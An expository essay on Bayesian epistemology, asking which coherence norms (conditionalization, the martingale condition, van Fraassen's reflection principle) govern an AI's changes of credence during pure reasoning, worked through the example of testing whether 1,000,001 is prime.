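# Coherence norms for an AI's changes of credence during pure deliberation

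## Changing one's mind without new evidence

People often become more or less confident of something just by thinking about it. A student rechecks a proof and grows surer of the theorem, or a detective rereads an old file and begins to doubt that the obvious suspect did it, though neither has learned anything new about the world. Many language models now do something that looks similar. They write out reasoning before they answer, and the answer can differ from the one they would have given immediately.

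Philosophers and statisticians have detailed rules for how confidence should change when new information arrives, but they agree much less about how it should change when none does. One proposal is that in both cases an agent (a person or machine that has opinions and acts on them) should be as confident now as it expects, on average, to be later. The reasoning is that if it expects on balance to be surer tomorrow, it should already be surer today. This is plausible for someone waiting for a weather forecast, but it is much less clear that this rule, or any rule, holds for an agent that is only thinking.

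### Credences and the rules for them

Most of the vocabulary comes from Bayesian epistemology, the study of rules for degrees of confidence. A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Credences are *coherent* when they agree with the axioms of probability. No credence is negative, the credences in all the possibilities add up to 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of the credences in each. Credences of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain are therefore incoherent, because they add up to 1.05. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the same two figures to show why incoherence is a problem. A person with those credences would pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if it rains, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if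 it doesn't. If she buys both, she loses $5 whether or not it rains.

Coherence concerns the credences an agent has at one moment. *Conditionalization* is the rule for getting from one moment to the next. On learning some piece of evidence E, the agent replaces her credence in a hypothesis H by her earlier credence in H given E:

new credence in H = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E)

where Cr stands for her old credences. Say a fair die has landed out of sight and someone reports that the number is even: the credence in a six goes from 1/6 to 1/3. The agent drops to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out (the one, the three and the five), then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. The two, the four and the six were equally likely before the report and are equally likely after it, which seems right, since the report gives no reason to favour any of them.

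Most Bayesians regard these two rules as the core of their subject. But conditionalization applies when new evidence arrives, and a good deal of thinking happens without any.

### Thinking, as opposed to looking, recalling and choosing

*Pure deliberation* is thinking that changes credences without any new observation of the outside world. Everyday thinking is rarely that pure. Skipper and Bjerring's *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* describes an employee wondering whether to ask for a raise. His boss is in a generous mood only if she cycled to work. He sees that her bicycle is not in the rack, so he puts off asking. Noticing the missing bicycle is observation, and recalling how the boss's mood relates to her cycling is remembering. Only his inference that she is not in a generous mood is pure deliberation. His decision to wait is a choice about what to do, not a change in his credences.

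Changing a credence by reasoning is easily confused with deciding how to act, because "deliberating" often means the latter in ordinary English. Staffel's *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes* separates the two with an example. Una, a beginning logic student, has to say whether a formula is a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever the facts are. Her credence that it is one starts at 50 per cent. She writes out a truth table, which covers every combination of true and false for the formula's parts, and her credence rises to 80 per cent. Then she constructs a proof as a check and becomes almost certain. In another version, she runs out of time before she can finish the proof and writes down "tautology" anyway. She has chosen an answer, but her credence is still 80 per cent.

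Staffel separates collecting evidence from evaluating it, and everything Una does is evaluation. Evaluation alone can reverse a conclusion. Staffel's detective, Fletcher, is 90 per cent confident that Fred is the murderer. She then looks more closely at the evidence against him and notices that it doesn't fit together, because someone has framed him. Her confidence drops to 2 per cent, though she has found no new clues.

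An AI that runs a calculator program or looks up a table of primes is observing, because it gets information from outside, however abstract the subject. Rereading its own working doesn't count as observing, because the page holds only what the AI put there. The same is true of Una's truth table, which was also on paper. Memory is harder to separate from reasoning. Lombrozo, in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, notes that a system with extremely reliable storage might recall what a system with less reliable storage has to reason out. If a calculation appeared many times in a language model's training text, the model may be repeating the result, and a reader may be unable to tell from the written steps.

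### Is 1,000,001 prime?

Someone asks an AI whether 1,000,001 is prime. The AI has no calculator, internet connection or stored answer. It starts out doubtful, since most numbers of that size are not prime. It finds that the number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so its credence that the number is prime rises a little. It then tries 7, 11, 13 and the other primes below 100. None of them divides the number, and its credence rises with each failure, because each one rules out a way the number could have turned out not to be prime. By this point the AI is fairly inclined to say yes. Then it tries 101, which goes into the number exactly 9,901 times, and its credence falls to almost zero.

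Between the question and the answer the AI saw nothing new. It had the whole number in front of it from the start.

(The story takes for granted that the AI has credences. For a language model that is a real question, and a separate one.)

An AI that does this in words produces a *chain of thought*, the text a language model writes as reasoning before its final answer. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next. Lombrozo gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023). When a user asked whether 420 is 60 per cent of 700, the model answered no, then worked out that 60 per cent of 700 is 420 and took back its first answer.

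GPT-4 also tested for primes much as in the story. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) reproduces its working for 7,937 and 2,647. Each time the model estimated the square root and tried the primes below it, which is the right method because a number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. It correctly answered that both numbers are prime, but its working was flawed. For 7,937 it stopped at 83 when it should also have tried 89, and the study notes an arithmetical mistake for 2,647.

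There is some reason to think that a language model needs the steps. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) argues that a transformer, the design behind most language models, cannot test whether a number is prime in a single pass, because the test takes too many operations in sequence. The argument rests on standard conjectures about how hard certain computations are, and it applies only to numbers above a certain size. If the argument is right, a transformer given a large enough number has to recall the answer, guess it or work it out in steps.

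People are in much the same position. In 1778, Euler tested whether 1,000,009 is prime in *Inquiring on whether or not the number 100009 is prime* (the English title omits a zero). The number was in a published list of primes, but Euler found two different ways to write it as a sum of two squares, 1000² + 3² and 972² + 235², which proves that it isn't prime. It equals 293 × 3,413. Euler lost whatever confidence he had in the list's entry through arithmetic alone.

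### An ideal agent with nothing to gain from thinking

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, thinking won't help, and we have to look at the coin. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and we haven't had time to do the calculation, thinking can and should change our view. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about the coin well, but it doesn't allow for uncertainty about the digit.

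Coherence requires *logical omniscience*, which is certainty of every logical truth and of every consequence of what one believes. Nobody has it. A logical truth holds in every possibility, and the credences in all the possibilities sum to 1, so the credence in a logical truth must be 1. Skipper and Bjerring add that, by the same axioms, if A entails B, an agent must be at least as confident of B as of A, however hard the entailment is to see. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate how odd this is. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" entails that it is, so a coherent agent must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

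The axioms of arithmetic imply that 101 divides 1,000,001, so a coherent agent that is certain of the axioms has a credence of 0 that 1,000,001 is prime, even before it considers the question. By that standard, the AI in the story was incoherent from its first guess until it tried dividing by 101.

Conditionalization doesn't provide a useful norm for changing one's mind without new evidence. Read literally, it applies only when evidence comes in, so it would leave the AI free to change its credences arbitrarily the rest of the time. Bayesians usually close this gap, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, by treating "no new evidence" as learning a logical truth, which rules out no possibility. Then no credence drops to zero, the scaling factor is 1, and every credence stays the same. This prevents arbitrary changes, but it also prevents sensible ones. In the standard example,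 Einstein rightly became more confident of general relativity in 1915 when he worked out that it accounted for a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit.

The agent that the rules describe would learn nothing from thinking because, as Skipper and Bjerring put it, "you cannot learn what you already know". Lombrozo makes a similar point from psychology. A system with unlimited resources could work out an observation's implications immediately, but minds with limited time and memory have to work them out later, when they need them.

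Even if the rules describe the right ideal, logical omniscience, being nearer to it at a given moment is a poor guide to whether a thinker is reasoning well. This is a problem for the view that real thinkers should get as close to the ideal as they can. The coherent credence that the AI's number is prime is 0, but each failed divisor sensibly raises the AI's credence, so it spends nearly all of its deliberation moving away from the ideal. An AI that had declared at the outset, for no reason, that the number was certainly not prime would have been closer to coherence on this point but a worse reasoner. Staffel makes the parallel point about Fletcher, who would be irrational to think Fred innocent before she had spotted what was wrong with the evidence.

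Staffel finds it unpromising to say that thinking produces new evidence, so that Una's truth table would count as evidence and the AI would gain a little more each time a division failed. On this view, Fletcher's evidence changed as she reasoned, so she could no longer say that she had misjudged it at first. Before she began, it would have supported no answer, or at most a neutral one. Someone could perhaps accept that, but a more basic problem is that "7 does not divide 1,000,001" is a truth of arithmetic. A coherent agent is already certain of it, so conditionalizing on it changes nothing. Calling it evidence helps only someone who has already dropped the requirement of logical omniscience, and attempts to do that systematically go back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

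### What there is to settle

Three questions about the AI and its number are easy to run together.

Staffel argues in *Pro tem rationality* that philosophers have no suitable theory of what makes an attitude rational while the reasoning is still going on, and her book *Unfinished Business* (2025) sets out to provide one. Even without a general rule, we can tell that some changes of credence are mistakes. Una would have made one if she had filled in her truth table, seen that every row came out true, and lowered her credence from 50 per cent to 10.

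Garrabrant and colleagues list several candidates for the norm that governs the change, if there is one. An agent that realises two claims exclude each other should have credences in them that sum to no more than 1, even if it can't yet tell whether either is true. An agent should also be well calibrated, so that about 70 per cent of the claims to which it gives a credence of 0.7 are true. The rule about expected credence differs because it concerns the agent's view of its own future credences. Meeting these requirements isn't enough for good thinking. Suppose an AI gives every number near a million the same credence of being prime, equal to the share of such numbers that are prime, and then stops thinking about the question. It is well calibrated and never expects its credence to move, but it is no use for finding out whether 1,000,001 is prime.

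*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests from the outside whether language models follow the rule about expected credence. It treats a chain of thought as a change of opinion, and uses a second model to score how confident the first appears at the beginning and end of the text. A single case shows very little, since a reasoner that ends up surer of its first opinion may have been right to. The test therefore checks, across many questions, whether the starting confidence by itself predicts the change. Under the rule, it shouldn't. The paper reports that it often did, across many models and several subjects, and takes this as a sign that the models were entrenching their initial opinions.

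The case for the test, however, relies on observation. He and colleagues reason that a rational agent's opinions change in response to new evidence, and they chose subjects in which new evidence could turn up. A model dividing 1,000,001 by 7, 11 and 13 gets no new evidence. If the rule against predictable changes in credence doesn't apply to an agent that is only thinking, such a change may not be a fault in the model. If the rule does apply, it needs an argument that holds for an agent that isn't logically omniscient and isn't observing anything.

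## The martingale condition: what it requires and what it allows

For an agent that learns by conditionalization, the rule about expected credence is a theorem, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose the agent is about to learn exactly one of the claims E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ. Write Cr for its credences now and Crᵢ for the credences it will have if it learns Eᵢ. Then for any hypothesis H:

Cr(H) = Cr(E₁) × Cr(H given E₁) + … + Cr(Eₙ) × Cr(H given Eₙ)

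Cr(H) = Cr(E₁) × Cr₁(H) + … + Cr(Eₙ) × Crₙ(H)

The first line is the law of total probability, which every coherent agent obeys. The second line uses conditionalization. An agent that learns Eᵢ will adopt its old credence in H given Eᵢ, so Cr(H given Eᵢ) equals Crᵢ(H). The right-hand side is now the agent's expected later credence, which is the average of the credences it might end up with, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

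Probability theorists call a sequence of quantities a martingale when the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the present value. The rule that present credence must equal expected later credence is therefore called the *martingale condition*. Denain and Steinhardt's *Beliefs Across Time* illustrates it with a forecaster who says on Monday and again on Tuesday how likely it is to rain on Friday. If she says 80 per cent every Monday and 20 per cent every Tuesday, she can't be well calibrated on both days. After a few weeks she ought to notice the pattern and change her Monday figure.

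The proof assumes that the agent knows in advance what it might learn. An AI about to divide a number by 7 does know, since 7 either goes in evenly or doesn't, but Fletcher the detective had no list of what she might learn when she sat down with the evidence against Fred. The proof also assumes that the agent will conditionalize and is sure that it will, so the second line guarantees nothing for an agent that expects to make mistakes in its reasoning. The weights in the expectation are the agent's own credences about what it will learn, which may be badly wrong.

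### The numbers for 1,000,001

About one in 14 numbers near a million is prime (the density is 1/ln 1,000,000), so an AI that knows only the size of its number should start with a credence of 0.072 that it is prime. Half of all numbers are not divisible by 2, two thirds are not divisible by 3, and four fifths are not divisible by 5, so the share not divisible by any of the three is 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5, or 4/15. Every prime of this size is in that share, so if the AI finds that its number is too, its credence should rise to 0.072 divided by 4/15, or 0.271. If the number is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, the credence falls to 0. The expected later credence is therefore 4/15 × 0.271, or 0.072, which equals the starting credence.

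The AI next finds that 7, 11 and 13 don't divide the number either, which raises its credence that the number is prime to 0.377. By the same arithmetic, ruling out the primes from 17 to 97 raises it to about 0.60. The AI then finds that 101 divides the number, so its credence falls to 0.

These figures are calculated as if 1,000,001 had been drawn at random from the numbers near a million. A logically omniscient agent couldn't treat it that way, because its credence starts at 0. The calculation shows what the condition requires if an agent may treat a number this way, but not whether it may, which is a question about logical learning.

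An AI can easily break the condition by resisting bad news. Suppose its credence rises to 0.271, as before, when 2, 3 and 5 all fail to divide the number, but falls only to 0.05 when one of them does, because it suspects a slip. Its expected later credence is then 4/15 × 0.271 + 11/15 × 0.05, or 0.109, well above the 0.072 it started from. Suspecting slips is fine, but an AI that makes them should also trust its failed divisions less, and then its credence wouldn't rise as high as 0.271.

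The condition does not limit the size of a single change in credence. The fall from 0.60 to 0 is allowed because the AI gave it only about a 1% chance and gave the remaining probability to a rise to about 0.61, so the small, likely rise balances the large, unlikely fall. An AI can therefore be almost sure which way its credence will move next and still meet the condition, which constrains only the average change.

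However, Pruss (2023) proves that a Bayesian agent cannot be certain that its credence will at some point rise above its present level. If it were certain, it could consider the first update after which its credence is higher. By a standard theorem about martingales, its expected credence after that update equals its present credence. But every credence it could have then is higher than its present one, so its expected credence must also be higher, which is a contradiction.

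### Whose expectation?

Someone who knows more than the agent can expect the agent's credence to drift in a direction the agent doesn't expect. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, imagine Alice, who is waiting for a signal about whether some claim is true, and Carroll, who already knows that it is. Alice expects no change in her credence on average, but Carroll expects it to go up. This is because Carroll considers a signal that would move Alice from p to q to be q/p times as likely as she does, so he gives more weight to the signals that raise her credence and less to those that lower it.

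The same happens with the AI. An onlooker who knows only that the number isn't prime expects the AI's credence to average 0.057 after the divisions by 2, 3 and 5, while the AI itself expects an average of 0.072. An onlooker who knows that the number is prime is certain that the credence will rise to 0.271. So a tester who tests the AI only on prime numbers will see its credence rise every time, and this is no evidence that it reasons badly.

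Carroll's advantage holds when he knows only that the claim is true. Hart and Rinott warn that if he knows more, he may expect Alice to move away from the truth. The warning fits 1,000,001 rather well, since anyone who knows that 101 is its smallest factor can predict that the AI's credence will climb to 0.60 before it collapses.

According to Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, an observer can infer very little from seeing that credences drift on average, even under favorable conditions. In Molavi's setup, a large group of agents start with the same credences and receive independent signals of the same kind. The observer sees exactly where all of their credences end up, but isn't told what the agents expected their signals to be. Molavi proves that when the number of possibilities is finite and the agents began by giving each of them some credence, *any* pattern of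 later credences is consistent with Bayesian updating. The only restriction is that Bayesian agents can't come to believe, on average, in something they had ruled out.

His example is worth working through, because at first it looks like a plain violation. Everyone starts at 0.5. A quarter of the agents move to 0.8 and the rest become certain, so the average goes from 0.5 to 0.95. But suppose that each agent had expected three kinds of signal:

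| Signal | Agent's credence that it will come | Later credence | How often it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately favourable | 0.3125 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Conclusive in favour | 0.25 | 1 | 75% |
| Conclusive against | 0.4375 | 0 | never |

The agents' expected later credence, calculated from their own probabilities, was 0.3125 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5. They conditionalized correctly and met the martingale condition, but they were wrong about what they would see.

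Molavi also proves that if the agents' credences about their signals match the true frequencies, the observed pattern is consistent with Bayesian updating exactly when the average later credence equals the earlier one. So the martingale condition is the only observable constraint that Bayesian updating places on agents with an accurate view of what they will learn. For other agents, an observer can hardly test whether they update as Bayesians. Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, concludes that many updating rules that look irrational produce the same behaviour as Bayesian updating from mistaken expectations.

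*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) has a formula for the size of the drift when an agent only partly trusts what it has heard about a source of signals. With two possible signals, it comes to the gap between how often one signal really arrives and how often the agent expects it, multiplied by the difference between the credences that the two signals lead to. Suppose a tester quietly removes every number that 2, 3 or 5 divides. The AI expects to survive those divisions 4/15 of the time and in fact always does. The drift is 11/15 × 0.271, or 0.199, which is the whole distance from 0.072 to 0.271. Anyone who compares a reasoner's average later credence with its first one is testing two things at once, its updating and its expectations about the questions. (The tests on language models face this problem too.)

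### How much a credence may move

The condition limits how much a sequence of credences can be expected to move. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure a sequence's movement as the sum of its squared changes. They measure the uncertainty of a credence p as p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. They show that, under the condition, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. If the agent is bound to end at a credence of 0 or 1, its expected movement over the whole sequence therefore equals the uncertainty of its first credence.

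This follows from the martingale condition with a line of algebra. For a single step from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

and the right-hand side averages zero because the expected value of q is p.

The AI's first credence of 0.072 gives an uncertainty of 0.067. Suppose we record its credence at the start, after 5, after 13, and when it has settled the question. There are then four possible outcomes for a number near a million.

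| The number | Share of numbers | The four credences | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 or 5 divides it | 73.3% | 0.072, 0, 0, 0 | 0.005 |
| Smallest factor is 7, 11 or 13 | 7.5% | 0.072, 0.271, 0, 0 | 0.113 |
| Smallest factor is larger, as with 1,000,001 | 11.9% | 0.072, 0.271, 0.377, 0 | 0.193 |
| Prime | 7.2% | 0.072, 0.271, 0.377, 1 | 0.439 |

The average movement, weighted by the shares, is 0.067, as it should be. On the path for 1,000,001 the AI moved 0.193, nearly three times that. This does not show that the AI reasoned badly, because about one number in five produces at least that much movement in an AI that does everything right. Augenblick and Rabin show that movement of k times the initial uncertainty or more has a probability of at most 1/k. By that bound, one could reject the AI's rationality at the usual 5 per cent level from a single path starting at 0.072 only if the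 movement were at least about 1.34.

Too little movement is even harder to detect from one path. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who wins unless he makes a gaffe. He has a tiny chance of making one each day and an even chance of finishing the campaign without any. If he does, an observer's credence that he will win rises gradually from 0.5 to 1. If it rises in a hundred equal steps, the movement is only 0.0025, compared with an expected 0.25, even though the observer has made no mistake. A chain of thought in which the AI grows steadily surer could also show this little movement without any mistake.

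The comparison becomes a usable test when there are many paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found about 20 per cent more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. In large betting markets on sports events, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal once they had removed very rapid price changes that looked like noise. The test can't detect a violation at 0.5, because the factor 2p − 1 is zero there. For example, it would miss a reasoner that always went from 0.5 to 0.75, even though this blatantly breaks the martingale condition.

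The condition also limits how likely a credence is to reach a high level. An agent that starts at p has at most a p/c chance of ever reaching c. Suppose the agent stops thinking as soon as it reaches c. If its chance of getting there is x, its expected credence when it stops is at least x × c, and that can't exceed p. Ramdas, in *Proof of Ville's inequality*, proves the general version, which Ville published in 1939. An AI that starts at 0.072 thus has at most an 8 per cent chance of ever being 90 per cent confident that its number is prime. Its chance of ever reaching 0.377 is at most 19 per cent. In the table its chance is exactly that, since the last two rows add up to 19 per cent.

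A corresponding limit applies to high credences. *Being Sure and Being Confident That You Won't Lose Confidence* (Pruss 2016) derives a formula for it. If an agent has a credence of 0.99 and is certain that it will always update as a Bayesian, it must be at least 90 per cent confident that its credence will never drop below 0.9. Repeated swings are even less likely. By a bound from Denain and Steinhardt, the chance that a credence will cross between 0.2 and 0.8 ten or more times is less than one in a million.

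### Credences that meet the condition and are still no good

An AI can satisfy all of these limits even if its changes in credence are unrelated to the truth. Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.5 in some claim A. It will toss a fair coin that it knows is irrelevant to A, then become certain that A is true if the coin lands heads and certain that A is false if it lands tails. Its expected later credence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so it meets the martingale condition. It also passes Augenblick and Rabin's test, because its movement of 0.25 equals the fall in its uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.

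The coin-tosser violates the *reflection principle*, a stronger requirement than the martingale condition. Reflection requires an agent's credence in A, supposing that its later credence in A will be r, to equal r. The coin-tosser will later be certain of A if and only if the coin lands heads. Since the coin is irrelevant to A, the agent's credence in A, supposing that it will later be certain of A, is still 0.5, but reflection requires 1. Any coherent agent that satisfies reflection also meets the martingale condition, which follows from averaging over the possible values of r and applying the law of total probability, but the coin-tosser shows that the converse is false.

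The difference matters for accuracy. The Brier score of a credence is its squared distance from 1 if the claim is true and from 0 if it is false, so lower is better. At 0.5 the AI scores 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. After the toss it is certain and equally likely to be right, scoring 0, or wrong, scoring 1, so its expected score has doubled to 0.5. Its uncertainty, as measured by p(1 − p), has fallen to 0, but that measure reflects only how sure the AI has become.

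A record of the credences alone wouldn't reveal this. A good Bayesian would produce the same sequence, 0.5 then 1 or 0.5 then 0, if the claim were "the coin lands heads" and she watched it land. Campbell and Engelund (2026), in *Embedding martingale diffusions as binary posteriors in sequential inference*, note that for any martingale that stays between 0 and 1, one can construct an event for which it gives the correct Bayesian credences. To detect the coin-tosser, one has to compare its credences with whether A is true, or ask for its credence in A on the supposition that it will become certain of A.

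Reflection doesn't rule out every useless thinker either. The AI that settles on 0.072, the share of primes near a million, and stops thinking meets the martingale condition trivially. It also satisfies reflection, because supposing that its later credence will be 0.072 gives it no information. Augenblick and Rabin point out that an agent that ignores a signal still passes their test, since its credences are those of a Bayesian who never received it. The AI that stops at 0.072 expects a Brier score of 0.067, which it could reduce to zero by testing whether any of the 168 primes below 1,000 divides the number.

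## The reflection principle and the arguments for it

The standard statement of reflection comes from Bas van Fraassen's *Belief and the Will* (1984). In symbols, for any credence r that the agent thinks it may come to have in a claim A:

Cr(A given that my later credence in A will be r) = r

If an agent found out today that tomorrow it will be 70 per cent confident of rain, and found out nothing else, it should become 70 per cent confident immediately.

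Evidence doesn't appear in the formula, so the principle could apply to thinking as well as to observation. Van Fraassen wanted a norm that covers both. He denies that rationality requires people to change their minds only by conditionalizing on evidence, and in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995) he offers reflection as part of what it requires instead. An AI dividing 1,000,001 by small primes needs such a norm, since conditionalization would leave its credences unchanged.

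### Three bets on Table Hands

The 1984 argument for reflection uses a *Dutch strategy*, a plan of bets over time that the agent considers fair when the bookmaker offers them but that together guarantee her a loss. In van Fraassen's example, H is the claim that the racehorse Table Hands will win, and E is the claim that the agent's credence in H will be 1/3 on the morning of the race. Today her credence in E is 0.4, and her credence that E is true and the horse loses is 0.3. Her credence that the horse loses given E is therefore 0.3/0.4, or 3/4, so her credence in H given E is 1/4 rather than the 1/3 that reflection requires.

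The bookmaker sells her three bets today, at prices she considers fair:

| Bet | What it pays | Price |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 if E is true and Table Hands loses | 0.3 |
| Second | 3/4 if E is false | 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45 |
| Third | 1/12 if E is true | 0.4 × 1/12 = 0.033 |

She has now paid 0.783. If E turns out false, only the second bet pays, so she gets back 0.75 and is down 1/30. If E turns out true, the third bet pays 1/12 and the bookmaker offers to buy back the first. By then her credence that the horse will lose is 2/3, so she considers 2/3 a fair price and sells. She has received 2/3 + 1/12 = 3/4, so she is again down 1/30 before the race has started.

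The loss equals the gap between the two credences, 1/3 − 1/4, multiplied by the 0.4 chance that E is true. The same method works on the coin-tosser, even though it meets the martingale condition. Its gap is 1 − 0.5 and the chance of certainty is 0.5, so it loses 0.25 for every 1 at stake.

The statistician Michael Goldstein had published essentially the same argument a year earlier, as van Fraassen acknowledges, for an equivalent principle about expectations. An agent that breaks the martingale condition is even easier to exploit. The AI that resists bad news, for example, has a credence of 0.072 that will become either 0.271 or 0.05 after the first divisions, and its expected later credence is 0.109. A bookmaker pays the AI 0.072 for a bet that pays 1 if the number is prime, and charges it 0.109 for a ticket that pays an amount equal to its later credence. After the divisions, he sells the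 bet back to the AI at that later credence. The ticket pays exactly the price of buying back the bet, so the AI has taken in 0.072, paid out 0.109, and lost 0.037 for certain.

These trades all work the same way whether the agent's credence changed because she heard a tip from the stable or because she just sat and thought. The bookmaker needs to know her credences, but nothing about horses or primes. If the argument is sound, it therefore also covers pure deliberation.

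In arithmetic, though, the phrase "sure loss" is ambiguous. In one sense, anyone who buys a bet that 1,000,001 is prime is sure to lose, because the number could not have been prime. Rescorla (2023), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, discusses a similar case. Hesperus and Phosphorus are two names for Venus, so someone who bets that they are different planets loses in every possible world. But if she doesn't know that both names refer to Venus, she may reasonably think she could win. Rescorla concludes that a loss is sure in the relevant sense only if the agent regards it as guaranteed. The AI's loss of 0.037 is sure in this sense, since the AI could calculate it before doing any division.

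### Would a careful agent lose?

In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), David Christensen replied that a bookmaker can exploit two people with different credences in the same way. Suppose a wife is 80 per cent confident of rain and her husband 60 per cent. A bookmaker sells her a one-dollar bet on rain for 80 cents and buys the same bet from him for 60, so the couple lose 20 cents between them whatever the weather. Christensen argued that this loss doesn't show that the couple must agree about rain, so a similar loss doesn't show that the agent must agree with the person she will be on the morning of the race.

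One could answer that an agent today has some control over how she will form her credences tomorrow, while a wife has no such control over her husband's. I think this is right, but it makes the argument depend mainly on the agent's control over her own thinking rather than on the lost money.

Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, makes a more damaging objection, which he credits to Isaac Levi. An agent who looks ahead will not buy the first three bets, because she can foresee that if E comes true she will sell the first bet back for 2/3 and lose 1/30 on the whole package. The package is therefore unfair even though each bet is fair on its own, and she declines it. Maher compares her to a gambler who must pay tax on winnings but can't deduct losses. Such a gambler may refuse an even bet on rain even if he thinks rain is exactly as likely as not.

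She may doubt that the bookmaker will come back on the morning of the race. Suppose he adds a gift of 0.01 to persuade her. If he isn't planning to come back, she expects to gain 0.01, and if he is, she will lose 0.023. She should accept as long as she puts the chance of his return below 30 per cent. It is not irrational for her to risk a loss that isn't certain. Maher gives the example of going for walks even though his neighbour could shoot him as he passes.

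Insisting that a rational agent never expects to make a choice she now considers bad does not help either. As Maher says, that claim restates the reflection principle, so the argument would be circular.

An agent who looks ahead can avoid the sure loss, but only by treating her own future choice as a hazard, much like the tax. *In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger 2013) argues that the bets are meant to expose this. On Huttegger's reading, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Dutch strategy is a diagnostic tool that reveals that the agent puts two prices on what is, by her own standards, the same bet. It doesn't show which price she should change, or even that she must change one. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, takes the bets to reveal self-doubt, not incoherence. An agent who expects to be drunk tomorrow has good reason to doubt herself, so the bets can't by themselves show that she is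 irrational.

### Credence as a commitment

Van Fraassen's second argument for the reflection principle, in 1984, was that someone who states a credence is making a commitment and not just describing a state of mind. It would be odd to say "if I promised to marry you, I still might not do it", because this undermines the promise in advance. He thought it equally odd to say "if I become 1/3 confident that the horse will win, the right figure will be 1/4".

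Maher accepts that credences are commitments but rejects the comparison. The agent who violates reflection expects to keep her commitment, since on race morning she will bet as her credence of 1/3 commits her to. She just doesn't endorse that commitment now, in the same way that a person of perfect integrity can say "if I decided to marry you, it would be a foolish decision".

By 1995 van Fraassen had stopped relying on Dutch strategies and put the point about commitment in terms of policies. He imagines a weather forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain on the evening news and revises the figure overnight by rules in a manual. Those rules guarantee that the morning figure will be below 20 per cent, whatever data come in. We can see that something is wrong with the forecaster's procedures without considering any bets. Van Fraassen's *General Reflection Principle* rules out such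 procedures by requiring an agent's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions that it thinks it may come to have.

This looks much weaker than the 1984 principle, but the AI that resists bad news still violates it. The AI's current credence of 0.072 does lie between its possible later credences, 0.05 and 0.271, but van Fraassen applies the principle to the expected value of any quantity. For example, a contract could take effect only if the AI's credence ends up at 0.05, and then pay the AI 0.95 if the number is prime and cost it 0.05 if not. After the divisions, the AI will value this contract at zero in every case: if its credence is 0.271, the contract is void, and if its credence is 0.05, the expected gain and loss balance. Today it values the contract at 11/15 × −0.05, or −0.037, because it knows that a number with a factor of 2, 3 or 5 isn't prime. The range of later values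 contains only zero, so −0.037 falls outside it.

One can write such a contract for any claim and any later credence, so the general principle entails the original one for an agent that has exact credences and always knows what they are.

The forecaster is a better model for a thinking AI than the bettor. An agent that can see a predictable bias in its reasoning can often reason differently, and if it can, it has little excuse for keeping the bias.

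### What the bookmaker has to know

Rescorla disputes the assumption that credences can be inspected. The Table Hands strategy works only if the bookmaker knows on race morning whether E is true. Suppose E is true and the horse will lose, but the bookmaker misjudges the agent's credence and doesn't offer to buy back the first bet. That bet pays 1 and the third pays 1/12, so the agent finishes 0.30 ahead. Rescorla thinks the agent can't solve this problem by sharing her credence, because people are often wrong about their own credences. He gives the example of a defence lawyer who is confident that his client is guilty but has convinced himself that he isn't confident.

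A cleverer set of bets won't save the sure-loss argument for reflection, at least against agents who conditionalize. Rescorla considers an agent with coherent credences who becomes certain of one claim from a fixed list and conditionalizes on it. He proves that, whether or not she satisfies reflection, no bookmaker can guarantee her a loss across all outcomes, including those where that claim is false. If she updates by any other rule, a bookmaker can guarantee her a loss. Rescorla concludes that the sure-loss argument for conditionalization, whatever its merits, doesn't extend to reflection.

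Van Fraassen (2023), in *Reflection and conditionalization*, defends the principles that Rescorla rejects. He connects them with the practical requirements that coherent credences and updating policies must meet, and he places Rescorla's results on the border between formal epistemology and theories of cognition. The two disagree partly about how much self-knowledge a norm of rationality may presuppose. A norm for ideal agents can presuppose a great deal, but a norm for people probably can't, because people often misjudge their own confidence.

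Rescorla's theorem gives less protection to an agent that only thinks, because it protects agents who conditionalize, and an agent that only conditionalized would not change its credences by thinking. His point about the mistaken bookmaker still applies, since an AI's later credence may be as hard to determine as a person's.

### What free thinking is worth

A different argument starts from the usefulness of information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who conditionalizes never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before deciding. Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990), extended the result to agents who satisfy reflection but may be unable to put what they learn into words.

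Maher lists four conditions that are together sufficient. First, the information is free, and getting it doesn't change which options are open. Second, the agent satisfies reflection for the changes of credence that may result. Third, the decision to get the information is not evidence about facts it doesn't cause. Fourth, the agent has coherent credences and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

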